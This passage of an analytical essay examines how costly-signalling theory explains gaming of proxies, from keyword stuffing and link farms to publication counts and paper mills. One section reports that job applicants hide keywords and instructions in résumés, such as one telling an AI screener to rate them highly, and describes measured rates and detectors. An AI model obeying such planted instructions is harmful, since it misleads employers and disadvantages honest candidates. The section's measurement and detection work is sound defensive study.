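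A penalty that abrupt is unlikely in nature, but Lachmann and colleagues prove that a smooth one can have nearly the same effect. To stop a male from exaggerating, the cost has to rise at least as fast as the benefit when he displays slightly more than his quality warrants. At lower levels of display, the cost can stay close to zero. They constructed such a cost curve for a version of Grafen's own model, in which honest males incurred almost no cost.

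The same thing can happen in Spence's job market if workers simply state "I am a strong worker", which costs nothing, instead of getting an education. A weak worker who says this gains 1 in wages but has a one in four chance of being exposed and paying a penalty of 5. The expected penalty is 1.25, so the lie isn't worth telling. Strong workers no longer have to spend 0.75 on education. But if the employer wrongly punished one honest worker in twenty, each would face an expected cost of 0.25. Lachmann and colleagues likewise find that honest signallers face higher costs when receivers sometimes misread them.

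Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the sparrow. A male sparrow's black bib shows other sparrows how well he fights, and it takes few resources to grow. Other sparrows can check the claim by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs overstate their strength. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before she chooses him, because it shows only in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict costly signals only where the two sides want different things and the receiver can't check the claim. They suggest that people will use costly signals in one-off dealings, about qualities that nobody can verify, or when the gain from lying would exceed any likely punishment.

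By that account, an applicant's claim to hold a degree can be easy to make and still believable, because an employer can telephone the university to check. A claim to be hard-working is harder to check, which makes it closer to the peahen's problem. Not every false statement has to be punished. Lachmann and colleagues note that a car dealer may face a lawsuit for overstating a car's fuel economy, but a customer is unlikely to punish a dealer for understating it.

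The two kinds of cost also differ in how long they last. When the cost lies in producing the signal, senders have a reason to look for easier ways to produce it, and if they find enough of them, the signal can stop indicating quality. Essay length has this weakness. When the cost comes from the receiver's response, senders cannot reduce it, and receivers have little reason to.

Penn and Számadó say that Grafen's mistake was to confuse total cost with marginal cost. His equations describe the added cost of a slightly larger display, and by themselves they don't determine the total cost to honest males. Grafen got a positive total only because he also assumed that the worst males had zero cost. Penn and Számadó write that the costs to honest signallers are "neither sufficient nor necessary" for honesty. The sparrow's bib shows that honesty doesn't require these costs, and Spence's useless job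 requirement shows that the costs don't guarantee it.

A signal can also separate strong workers from weak ones when they differ in benefits instead of costs. Suppose that education costs everybody 0.5 a unit, which left Spence's employer with no usable threshold. If the employer dismisses weak workers halfway through the contract, a weak worker who gets in gains only 0.5, while a strong one still gains 1. A weak worker will then stay out if the threshold is above 1, and a strong worker will reach it if it is below 2. The usable range is therefore the same as in the original example, even though costs are now equal. Spence's result about equal costs holds only when both kinds of worker have the same amount to gain. This matters for any charge that is the same for everyone, such as a flat application fee.

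Biologists still disagree about what to call the corrected theory. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want to drop both "handicap" and "costly signalling", and to explain honesty by trade-offs between what signallers gain and lose by exaggerating. They expect deception where those trade-offs disappear. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) kept the word "handicap" but derived both costly and effectively free signals from a single theory. The anthropologist Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, had also warned that some honest signals cost little and that some of signallers' costs are unrelated to honesty.

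For a filter designer, the disagreement over names matters little. Both sides accept that honest candidates' effort is poor evidence that a signal is reliable. Lachmann and colleagues recommend altering signals experimentally and observing what happens. Walsh and Ivan did something like this when they padded answers and had a program grade them again, though they measured only how the padding affected the scores, not how much effort it would take a candidate.

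### Waste and unfairness

Spence's kind of signal can waste effort. If half the workers are weak and nobody signals, everybody earns the average, 1.5. With signalling, weak workers get 1, and strong workers get 2 minus at least 0.5 for their education, so both groups lose. The losses can also be larger than the sorting requires. An education threshold of 1.9 separates the workers no better than one of 1.1, but it leaves each strong worker with 1.05 instead of 1.45. Competition between applicants does not bring the higher threshold down, because anyone who falls short of it looks weak.

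Such signals may also favour people with money or spare time. Spence's argument requires that education cost less for more productive workers, but in practice its cost also depends on whether they can pay for a tutor or take a month off. Suppose a unit of education costs 0.8 for a strong applicant with two jobs and 0.6 for a weak applicant with a good tutor. If a raise of 1 requires 1.5 units, the strong applicant stays out because reaching the threshold would cost 1.2, while the weak one gets in at a cost of 0.9. Perelman made a similar complaint that wealthier candidates can buy coaching for essay tests.

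Signaling can be unfair even when two groups face the same costs. Spence imagines men and women with the same abilities and the same costs of education, and an employer who expects 1.1 units of education from a strong man and 1.9 from a strong woman. Both thresholds lie between 1 and 2, so each separates strong workers from weak ones, and the employer's experience confirms both. Nothing in the market makes the two thresholds converge, so a strong woman continues to bear a cost of 0.95 for the same wage that a strong man gets at a cost of 0.55.

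Spence partly answers the complaint about waste. Education produces nothing in the example, but a real economy gains when the right people end up in the right jobs, and Spence accepts that a signal that helps with this has some social value. Whether it is worth its cost depends on what employers could realistically use instead.

Strong workers bear much of the loss if they have nothing to replace the signal. Suppose that 80% of workers are weak. Without a signal, everyone earns 1.2, so a strong worker receives 0.8 less than the work is worth. With an education threshold of 1.1, the same worker would keep 1.45 after paying for the education. If strong workers could earn 1.3 on their own, they would refuse to work for 1.2, leaving the employer with only weak workers, whom it would pay 1. George Akerlof described this kind of unravelling in 1970, using the market for used cars. In *When trusted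 signals collapse*, Stafford connects that paper with a recent case on a freelancing site, where the ablest workers were hired less often once their written proposals stopped being informative.

So abolishing a costly signal also harms some people, possibly including a strong applicant who is poor and may have had no other way to stand out. But this does not justify setting a threshold of 1.9 when 1.1 would be enough, or using a signal whose cost depends mostly on wealth.

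Putting the burden on cheats would answer both complaints better, because honest candidates would bear little of it whatever their means. But evaluators would have to be able to check claims and punish false ones, and most adopted filters to save the time that checking takes. They could check a random sample, but if they checked one application in twenty, the penalty needed to deter a false claim would be about twenty times what the candidate could gain from it. Most evaluators can do no more than reject the application.

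## Keywords in web search and job screening, from the 1990s

Web search engines can do little to punish cheats. They can rank a page low or leave it out, much as an employer can reject an application, but the page's owner can put up another one the next day. In the 1990s, search engines also relied heavily on keywords, which are much easier to fake than an education or a peacock's train.

### Scoring a page by its words

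A keyword filter compares the words in a document with a list of wanted words. In web search, the list is the user's query. Rare words such as "puncture" deserve more weight than common ones such as "the", because they are better clues to what a page is about. The standard weighting method, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in the document and falls with its frequency across all documents.

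*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) gives a simple version of TF-IDF scoring. Term frequency (TF) is the number of times a word appears on a page, divided by the total number of words on the page. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is the number of documents in the collection, divided by the number that contain the word. To score a page, the search engine multiplies TF by IDF for each query word on the page, then adds up the results.

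Suppose 10 pages in a collection of 1,000 contain "puncture" and 100 contain "repair", so the inverse document frequencies are 100 and 10. Somebody searches for "puncture repair", and the search engine scores two pages of 20 words each. One reads, "To repair a puncture, take off the tyre, find the hole in the inner tube, roughen it and patch it." The other reads, "Our shop sells bicycles, helmets, lights, locks and bells, and every puncture is a chance to buy a new bicycle."

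| Page | "puncture" | "repair" | Total words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Shop | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 × 100 = 5.0 |
| Shop, with "puncture" added five times | 6 | 0 | 25 | 0.24 × 100 = 24.0 |

The useful page scores slightly higher at first. After the shop adds "puncture" five times, its page scores more than four times as high as the useful page. Some versions use the logarithm of the document ratio. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) uses one of these to measure how closely cover letters match job advertisements. The logarithm reduces the advantage of rare words but does not discount repetition, so the shop's page would still score about three times as high.

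Typing a word five more times takes almost no effort, whether the page is good or bad. In Spence's model, an employer has no usable education threshold when education takes the same money and effort for every worker. A search engine that relies on word counts has the same problem.

### Repeated and hidden words

Keyword stuffing is filling a page with words to make it rank higher. According to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, some page owners repeated a few words to score very high on one query, while others added huge numbers of unrelated words, sometimes entire dictionaries, to score a little on many. The second approach worked best for obscure queries, where so few other pages matched that even a low score could put a page near the top. When search engines began to filter out plain repetition, some owners scattered the words through copied news articles instead.

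*Hyperlink Analysis for the Web* (Henzinger, 2001) gives the example of a page that would rank well for "car" because it repeats the word 1,000 times. Such a page would put off anyone who opened it, which was the main drawback of keyword stuffing. To avoid this, some owners made the extra words the same colour as the background, and others sent search engines a different page from the one visitors saw.

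Stanford University researchers Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page complained in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) that keyword matching returned too many poor results and that many companies specialized in manipulating it. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed itself among the top ten results for its own name.

Search results were also poor for reasons other than gaming. The largest search engines covered about 100 million documents by then, up from 110,000 for an early one in 1994, but people still looked at only the first few tens of results. Word-matching formulas favoured very short pages, where each matching word makes up a large share of the text. For the query "Bill Clinton", Brin and Page saw a major search engine return a page that contained only a picture and a three-word insult, which could have happened even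 if the page's author wasn't trying to fool anybody.

Search engines almost completely stopped one kind of keyword stuffing. Page owners could describe their pages in meta tags, labels in a page's code that visitors don't normally see. By 2005, so many owners had stuffed these tags with keywords that search engines gave them little weight or ignored them. Owners then had little to gain from stuffing the tags, but search engines also lost the information in accurate tags.

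### Links as a costlier proxy

Brin and Page presented a prototype search engine, Google, that judged a page partly by the links other pages made to it. An owner can put any word on their own page, but a link from somebody else's page normally requires that person's cooperation. Henzinger, then Google's director of research, explained that such links add an unbiased judgement if the people who make them are independent of the page's owner. Readers recommend a useful page by linking to it, while the owner of a useless page has to get links by persuasion, payment or deceit. Links are therefore harder to get for bad pages than for good ones, as Spence's model requires of a signal.

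A simple count of links would have been easy to game, since anyone can create many pages that all point to one. Brin and Page's measure, PageRank, gives more weight to a link from a page that itself has a high PageRank, and less weight if that page links to many others:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to page A, C is the number of links on each of them, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Each page's score depends on the scores of others, so a computer starts with arbitrary values and recalculates them until they settle.

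A page with no incoming links gets the minimum PageRank, 0.15. A link from a page with a PageRank of 100 and ten outgoing links adds 8.5 to the PageRank of the page it points to. If the linking page had the minimum PageRank instead, its link would add only about 0.013, and 667 such links would be needed to add 8.5.

But each page gets its 0.15 just for existing, and someone who owns many pages can pass most of that to a single target. If they create 1,000 pages that contain only a link to the target, its PageRank is 0.15 + 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 128. That is about what it would get from 15 pages with a PageRank of 10 that link only to it.

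Brin and Page mentioned a variant that gives the minimum PageRank only to a chosen page or group of pages, which they thought could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". The 1,000 empty pages would then have nothing to pass on unless a page with some PageRank linked to them. However, somebody would have to choose the trusted pages, and a good new site would also score nothing until links from those pages reached it.

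### Link farms and reworded articles

The protection PageRank offered therefore depended on the cost of running 1,000 web pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote in 2005 that building a link farm, a large group of sites that exist to link to a target, had been "prohibitively expensive a few years ago". Link farms had since become very common because domain names and hosting had become much cheaper.

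Owners also posted links in blog comments, swapped links with one another, and bought expired domain names, which other sites often still linked to. Some published useful material, such as copies of technical manuals, to attract honest links that would also benefit a hidden target.

By 2001, companies that manipulated rankings had moved on to links. Henzinger wrote that year that search engines would have to design better methods and keep them secret, because any disclosure led to more manipulation.

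Some spam sites achieved a high PageRank. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report a study of some 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. The researchers divided the sites into 20 groups, from the highest PageRank to the lowest, each with 5% of all PageRank. The top group contained only 86 sites and the second 665. They drew 50 sites from each group and could classify 748 of the 1,000. Overall, 18% were spam. The share was almost 20% in the second group and close to half in the ninth and tenth.

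Some people could use spam to get nearly to the top, and many could reach the middle. The percentages for single groups are rough because each is based on at most 50 sites. The study also can't show how much links had helped, because it didn't include a comparison with a search engine that used only keywords. Two other studies, from 2002 and early 2003, found that 7% to 8% of pages were spam. Comparing those figures with the AltaVista study's doesn't show that spam was growing, because the AltaVista study counted sites instead of pages and deliberately included many with high PageRank.

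Link farms needed text as well as links, but search engines could recognize copied pages, so farm operators used programs that randomly replaced words in existing articles with synonyms. Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law* (2023) traces this practice, known as article spinning, from link farms to scientific papers, where it also fooled simple plagiarism checks. In these papers, "random forest", a standard statistical method, became "irregular woodland", and "naive Bayes" became "gullible Bayes".

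Reworded articles took little effort to produce, but any attentive reader could see something was wrong with them. Language models removed this drawback. Language Log predicted that they would take over the production of fake papers and eliminate most of the odd phrases. It noted that they also offered new possibilities for link farms.

### Google's current rules

Google has described spam as techniques that "attempt to mimic" signals of quality "without actually delivering" it, which is close to the definition of gaming. Its spam policies still prohibit keyword stuffing, hidden text and links created mainly to influence rankings, but make exceptions where the same technique serves readers. For example, a page may hide text in an expandable menu or include text that only a blind person's screen reader detects. A page may also include paid links if its code marks them as paid.

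In March 2024, Google (2024) announced three new policies, including one against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages primarily to manipulate rankings and not to help users. The current wording applies "no matter how it's created", and its examples include AI-generated text, synonym-swapped copies and passages stitched together from other sites. Whether pages break the rule depends on the owner's purpose and the pages' value to users, so AI-written text and large numbers of pages are not prohibited as such. Google can't observe purpose or value directly, so it has to infer them from features of the pages, which are again proxies.

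The other two policies concern reputation. One prohibits buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its search ranking, such as by putting casino pages on a former elementary school's site. The other prohibits publishing somebody else's material on an established site mainly because that site already ranks well. People's willingness to buy or rent a site's reputation suggests that a good reputation is still hard to build.

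When an outsider pays to publish pages on a site to benefit from its reputation, Google's response depends on where the searcher is. For searchers outside the European Economic Area, reviewers may penalize the pages. For searchers inside it, Google may instead treat the pages as separate from the host site, without penalizing them, so that its systems learn over time to rank them on their own merits rather than the host's reputation.

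Sites that break Google's rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and an owner who keeps creating new sites to get around the rules may face broader action. The penalty for faking a signal therefore comes partly from the receiver, as it does when sparrows attack a rival with an exaggerated bib. But it mostly deters owners who have something to lose, and someone who can generate a thousand pages in an afternoon loses little when Google removes them. Google's definition of spam now also includes attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results.

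### What hiring software matches

Employers use similar methods to sort job applications. An applicant tracking system stores résumés and helps recruiters search, rank or filter them. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) models older systems as extracting a set of required terms from the job description, counting how many appear in the résumé, and advancing the candidate if the count reaches a threshold.

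Repeating a word gains nothing under this rule, because each term counts only once. But an applicant who copies every required term from the job description will pass at any threshold the employer could set. The rule also screens out capable people who use different words. If the job requires "SQL", a language for querying databases, an applicant who writes only about "relational databases" gets no credit for SQL.

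Newer systems convert the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measure how similar the lists are. This helps the applicant with the relational databases, but a résumé that copies the job description will still score high.

Keywords can be poor evidence even when nobody has faked them. *Decision Traces* (2026) compared résumé keywords with later sales performance at an insurance company. Of 3,597 keywords, 70% were associated with worse performance. The median odds ratio was 0.749, so people whose résumés contained a typical keyword had about a quarter lower odds of success. One suggested explanation is that experienced agents brought habits that did not suit the company. Another is that people with long keyword lists were writing to pass the screening filter.

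Selection could also produce this result. The company had sales figures only for people it hired, and those hired without the usual keywords may have had other strengths. Keywords would then seem a worse predictor of sales among employees than they were among applicants.

### Automatic rejection

Many applicants believe that software rejects their résumés for arbitrary reasons. *Can AI 'prompt-injections' actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) cites a World Economic Forum figure that more than 90% of employers use an automated system to rank or filter applications. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) reports that most such systems compare a résumé's text with the job's criteria. In a Harvard Business School study cited in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), 88% of executives believed that their own systems were unintentionally filtering out qualified people.

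None of this shows that software rejects most applicants, or that it does so arbitrarily. The Harvard figure is based on what executives believed, not on a count of people rejected. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant interviewed by Dodds, calls arbitrary rejection by AI mostly a myth and blames a crowded job market. If 500 people apply and 10% are good, he says, the employer will not interview all 50 good candidates. His view is based on experience rather than data, and several applicants said online that employers had admitted the software wrongly rejected them.

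The difference between ranking and rejection may matter little to an applicant. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 500 résumés, the person ranked 300th gets the same result as if the software had rejected them.

### How common hidden keywords are

Some applicants hide keywords in their résumés, often in white or tiny letters, so that software reads them and people do not. Fortune (2024) reported the return of this trick, which was already years old. Since hiring software began to use language models, some applicants have also hidden instructions, such as one to rate the candidate highly. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and some also use the term for hidden keywords.

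The best measurement of hidden text in résumés comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They examined 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruiting software company, and found hidden text meant to influence screening in 2,030 of them, about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text consisted of skills, experience or other professional content instead of commands. Some applicants had copied the job's requirements word for word. Applicants had been hiding text since at least 2019, well before employers commonly screened with language models.

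In the collection with the longest history, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

Zhang and colleagues estimate from manual checks that about 14% of the résumés the detector flagged were flagged wrongly, often because a template had left decorative or invisible text behind. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither this detector nor a second one had flagged. But a sample of 100 can't rule out a miss rate of 3%, so the true share of résumés with hidden text could be several times the measured 1%.

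Hiring companies report different rates of hidden text in résumés. Greenhouse, whose software processes 300 million résumés a year, found it in 1% of those from the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, finds it in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Its head of AI solutions, Max Leaming, told Dodds that the share across all its résumés was probably in single digits. The companies may define hidden text differently, and a looser definition would include text left over from templates.

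In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of American job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters, a far higher figure than the scans found. The survey counted people and the scans counted documents, so someone who used hidden text once could count as a user in the survey without affecting the scan results much. Even so, 41% of people is hard to reconcile with 1% of résumés, and the survey is a poor guide to how many applications contain hidden text.

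### What employers did in response

Hidden text is unusually cheap to detect because software can compare the text in a résumé file with what a reader would see. Zhang and colleagues' main detector looks for text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, then uses a language model to check whether that text looks like an attempt at manipulation. The detector takes 1.35 seconds and costs about $0.0001 per résumé, or about $20 for the whole collection. HireEZ now uses it, along with a slower detector that compares an image of each page with the extracted text.

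General-purpose detectors did much worse. In a test, two of them caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés, because they look for commands and most applicants hid ordinary professional content instead. A third detector caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged were manipulated.

Other defences make hidden text less useful. Leaming says that ManpowerGroup's system extracts only the parts of a résumé that it classifies as important. Peditto says that most tracking systems show recruiters all the text, even hidden text, and that most recruiters would refuse to talk to an applicant who had tried this. Many recruiters also rely on "knockout questions", which ask applicants directly about requirements, and changing the résumé does not affect the answers. Applicants can still lie, but an employer can check some of the answers later.

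There is little evidence on whether hidden text works. Recruiters interviewed by Built In say that it does not influence their software, although they have an obvious reason to say so. Two job seekers told the New York Times that they got more interviews after adding hidden prompts, but nobody knows how many they would have gotten otherwise. Zhang and colleagues had no hiring decisions to compare. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion raised candidates' rankings among similar candidates when few used it, but stopped working once it became widespread.

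Replacing a keyword counter with a language model may not improve screening. Webster tested eight AI platforms with mismatched and keyword-stuffed résumés, and several failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

Fast detection seems to have made hiding keywords riskier without ending it. The share of résumés with hidden text fell after 2024, but in the hireEZ collection for which Zhang and colleagues knew the total number of applications, the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because applications grew faster than the share fell. The detectors also can't catch an applicant who copies the job's requirements in visible text. Peditto points out that writing an effective hidden prompt would require detailed knowledge of the recruiter's criteria, which the applicant could simply use to tailor the résumé instead. To find out whether the visible claims are true, employers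 still need the reference calls, skills tests and trial projects that Dartmouth recommends, which take far longer than scanning for hidden text.

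## Rewarding volume: counts of papers and of AI use

An evaluator can count items without opening them, whereas a person or program has to open a text to measure its length, rare words or keywords. Governments have paid universities by the number of papers they publish, and universities have promoted scientists on a similar basis. By 2026, some technology companies were ranking their staff by how much text they exchanged with AI systems.

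### What a count rewards

A count gives every qualifying item the same value, so the tenth paper doesn't have to be as good as the first. Someone who wants a higher count can split one finding into several papers, lower their standards, or automate part of the work, as scientists who publish more with the help of language models have done. Suppose a careful paper takes a researcher 20 weeks and a thin one five. In 40 weeks the researcher can finish two careful papers or eight thin ones, and an evaluator who only counts will prefer the eight.

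Padding is harder to notice in a count of papers than in an essay, where it annoys the reader. If someone writes eight thin papers, a reviewer who sees only one may find it acceptable. Some conferences cap the number of submissions per author, which limits the gain from writing all eight.

How well a count measures quality therefore depends on the test each item must pass to be counted. If the test is demanding, a weak researcher will struggle to pass it eight times, and the count will separate weak researchers from strong ones, as Spence's education threshold did. If the test is easy, an extra paper takes both kinds of researcher about the same effort. Researchers also choose where to submit, so the test they face is effectively that of the easiest outlet that qualifies.

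Indonesian academics seem to have responded to promotion rules by publishing more conference papers, which are usually shorter than journal articles and get through review faster. Government guidelines from 2012, 2014 and 2017 encouraged them to publish in internationally indexed sources but did not distinguish between the two. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings publications* (Purnell, 2019) reports that the share of conference papers in Indonesia's output then rose far above the global norm, which happened in no other country in South-East Asia. In the conference series that Indonesians used most, a growing share of the conferences also took place in Indonesia. Purnell considered several explanations and judged the promotion rules the most likely. Newer guidelines give journal articles slightly more credit than conference papers.

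### Australian universities in the 1990s

Most arguments about paying for publications go back to Australia. From the early 1990s, the government used a formula to divide the part of its block grant to universities that was meant for research, about 5% of the total. It began collecting publication counts in 1993 and added them to the formula in 1995. Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, calculated that a journal article was worth A$761 to a university in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, by which time the government was distributing far more money this way. A book was worth five articles, and an article in *Nature* earned the same as one in any other peer-reviewed journal.

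Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific journals, into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles. She then calculated how Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter had changed.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
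| Next quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Next quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Universities gained in every quarter of the journals after the government began counting papers, but they gained most where papers were probably easiest to publish. The pattern held in nearly every field. Butler also checked other explanations. Institutions that had recently become universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had risen no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO, which were not subject to the formula, showed no similar turning point.

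These comparisons make it likely that something specific to universities changed. They are weaker evidence that the formula caused the change, because the government made other reforms to universities at about the same time.

Butler's 2003 paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, made the case famous. Australia's share of the papers in the index had grown by 25% in a decade. But between 1988 and 1993 the country fell from sixth to tenth among 11 countries, most of them rich, ranked by citation impact, which compares a country's share of citations with its share of papers. Butler blamed a growing "culture of evaluation" that rewarded totals and paid little attention to quality.

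A country can publish more good papers and still fall in such a ranking. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers in strong journals, with ten citations each, and 100 in weak journals, with two citations each. The average is six citations per paper. If its papers in strong journals increase by 28% and its papers in weak journals double, its total citations rise from 1,200 to 1,680, but the average falls to about 5.1. Some people who saw Butler's data called it good news because Australia now also had more papers in the best journals. Butler replied that the government had meant to reward quality, and that counting papers does not measure it.

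### The dispute over the harm

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis with more years of data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia had increased its share of papers and the quality of its research. Even a reconstruction of Butler's own data gave little support for a decline. If paying for output affects quality at all, they wrote, the effect "is positive and not negative". They also found that the average impact of a paper had risen, so the disagreement is about more than totals and averages.

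Part of the dispute is about timing. Australia had fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before publications were added to the formula. According to Purnell, the critics argued that Butler had looked too early to see the policy's effects, and Butler answered in 2017 that universities had known the policy was coming and responded in advance. This is plausible, since papers take years to produce and managers can plan ahead, but it makes the claim harder to test. If universities could have started responding at any point before the policy, a decline in the late 1980s fits the explanation as well as one in the late 1990s would.

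Butler also objected that the critics had treated papers in low-impact journals as low quality. The objection is fair, but it also limits what her own figures can prove. The doubling in the least cited quarter shows where the additional papers went, but not that they were bad or that their authors would otherwise have written better ones.

In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) examined why the two sides read the same country so differently. Gareev and Peker (2023) report in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* that Martin tried to reconcile the two views and thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Gareev and Peker then looked for both effects in data on Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions whose papers attracted more citations tended to publish more, as Butler's critics would expect, though the link weakened at higher levels. Regions with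 a larger share of their papers in top journals tended to publish less, which fits Butler's account. The verdict can therefore depend on whether quality is measured by citations or by journals. The study describes how regions differed and changed, but doesn't isolate the effect of a payment.

It may be impossible to settle what happened in Australia, because there was no comparable country without the policy to compare it with. *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, an introduction to research on science policy, notes that several reviews have found little convincing evidence that such policies change what scientists do. The Australian figures are good evidence that universities publish more when somebody counts their papers, but we can learn little from them about whether the research gets worse.

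Most universities wanted to keep the count. In 1999 a government discussion paper said that the count had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality" and proposed dropping it. The body that represented the universities argued for keeping it, and the government agreed. Publications notionally determined 10% of the largest fund, but more than half the universities, especially smaller ones, got more than 10% of their money from that fund through publications, and one got more than 40%. When funding depends on a proxy, those who benefit have a reason to defend it, even if it measures nothing useful.

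### Norway's weighted count

Norway introduced its own count in the 2000s and tried to avoid the Australian problem. The system, which Schneider describes in *Publications or Citations*, put journals and book publishers on two levels. The upper level contained the leading outlets, which together produce about a fifth of the world's publications in each field, and a publication there earned more points. Universities also had to share the points for a paper among its authors.

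Splitting a paper's points between universities removes one easy way to raise a count. If two scientists at different universities each write a paper and add the other's name to it, a simple count credits each university with two papers. Under the Norwegian rule, each university gets half a point per paper, the same total it would have received for one paper by a single author.

The two levels do less to prevent splitting. Suppose a paper in a leading journal earns three points and a paper elsewhere earns one. A scientist with a result good enough for a leading journal loses a point by splitting it into two papers published elsewhere, but gains a point by splitting it into four. The weights raise the number of papers needed to make splitting such a result worthwhile, but a result too weak for a leading journal still earns more points when split in two.

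Norway's international output rose considerably, but its citation impact only slightly. In *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared Norway with Australia and favoured the Norwegian model. A reply, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, argues that their own evidence contradicts that conclusion.

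However that dispute ends, Norway's government wanted more international publications and got them. The same is true of Spain, which from 1989 paid salary bonuses to researchers who published in prestigious journals. A count works best when the evaluator wants more of what is counted. Australia's funding didn't meet that condition, because it rewarded the quantity of research when the aim was to improve its quality.

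### Paper mills

Unlike the Australian scientists, who still had to do some research to raise their count, customers of paper mills can raise theirs without doing any. Paper mills are businesses that produce fabricated or very poor papers in bulk and sell them, or sell places on their author lists.

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, combined several collections of papers that experts suspected of coming from such businesses, 32,786 papers in all. The experts had mostly looked for unexpected similarities, such as text or images repeated across papers by supposedly unrelated authors. The number of suspected papers published each year doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers doubled every 15 years. At those rates, suspected fakes increase about tenfold in five years,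 and papers overall increase by about a quarter.

The collection includes only papers that someone caught. Richardson and colleagues say that most paper-mill products probably remain undetected, and that more searching could make fraud appear to grow when only detection has. The tenfold figure may therefore exaggerate the growth of fraud, even if the collection greatly understates the amount of fraud.

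The study also gives some idea of how the fakes pass peer review. At *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor responsible for each paper, Richardson and colleagues used statistical tests to identify 45 suspicious editors. They were 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers, but they accepted 30% of the papers it later retracted. Some concentration was inevitable, because retractions were one of the criteria used to identify them. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group of editors sent most of their own submissions to one another. More than half of the papers this group accepted have since been retracted, with almost identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

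In the case Butler described, the Australian universities appear to have looked for easier reviewers. A paper mill can instead have a reviewer who is working with it. When it does, a count of peer-reviewed papers is no evidence of their quality, however strict the journal's official standards are.

Journals and databases have two main penalties. A journal can retract a paper, and a database such as Scopus or Web of Science can stop listing a journal, which makes publishing there useless to scientists whose universities credit only listed journals. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, an Indian business that advertises journals in which it can guarantee publication. Of the 39 Scopus-listed journals that ARDA offered in 2020, Scopus later removed 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of all the journals it listed. But after Scopus removed one group of them, ARDA replaced the whole group on its website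 in May 2021. ARDA's list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024.

The two databases each remove about a hundred journals a year, for all reasons combined, and roughly ten times as many journals publish papers from mills. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), Richardson estimates that journals will eventually retract only about one in four paper-mill papers, and that fewer than one in ten will ever be in a journal that a database has removed. With a one-in-four chance of retraction, the harm to the buyer would have to be more than four times the paper's benefit to deter the purchase. The retraction may also come after the buyer has used the paper to get a job.

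Richardson explains the buyers' reasoning with a game. Five players each have $10 and can put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally among all five. If everyone contributes, each player gains $5. If one player keeps the $10, that player gains $12 from the pot and the others gain only $2 each. All five do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does, but each player gains more by keeping the money. Counting papers makes this problem worse in science because it rewards people for the work they can show, whether or not they contributed anything.

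The study of fraud doesn't prove that counting papers caused it, and people might buy papers for prestige in any system. But demand is high in some places. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents at hospitals in southwest China in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them, or written papers for others. The figure covers very different kinds of conduct, so the share who had bought a fabricated paper may be much lower.

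### Counting tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. AI companies usually charge by the token, so employers can see how many each worker has used. By 2026 some employers treated high token use as a sign that a person was working well with AI, and people began to call the pursuit of high numbers "tokenmaxxing". Il Post's *Nelle aziende di tecnologia si fa a gara a chi usa più AI* (2026) reported in April that workers at technology companies were competing to use the most AI and displaying their consumption as proof of productivity. In May, Mousicos (2026) described tokenmaxxing in *What is Tokenmaxxing* as a way to impress managers and co-workers.

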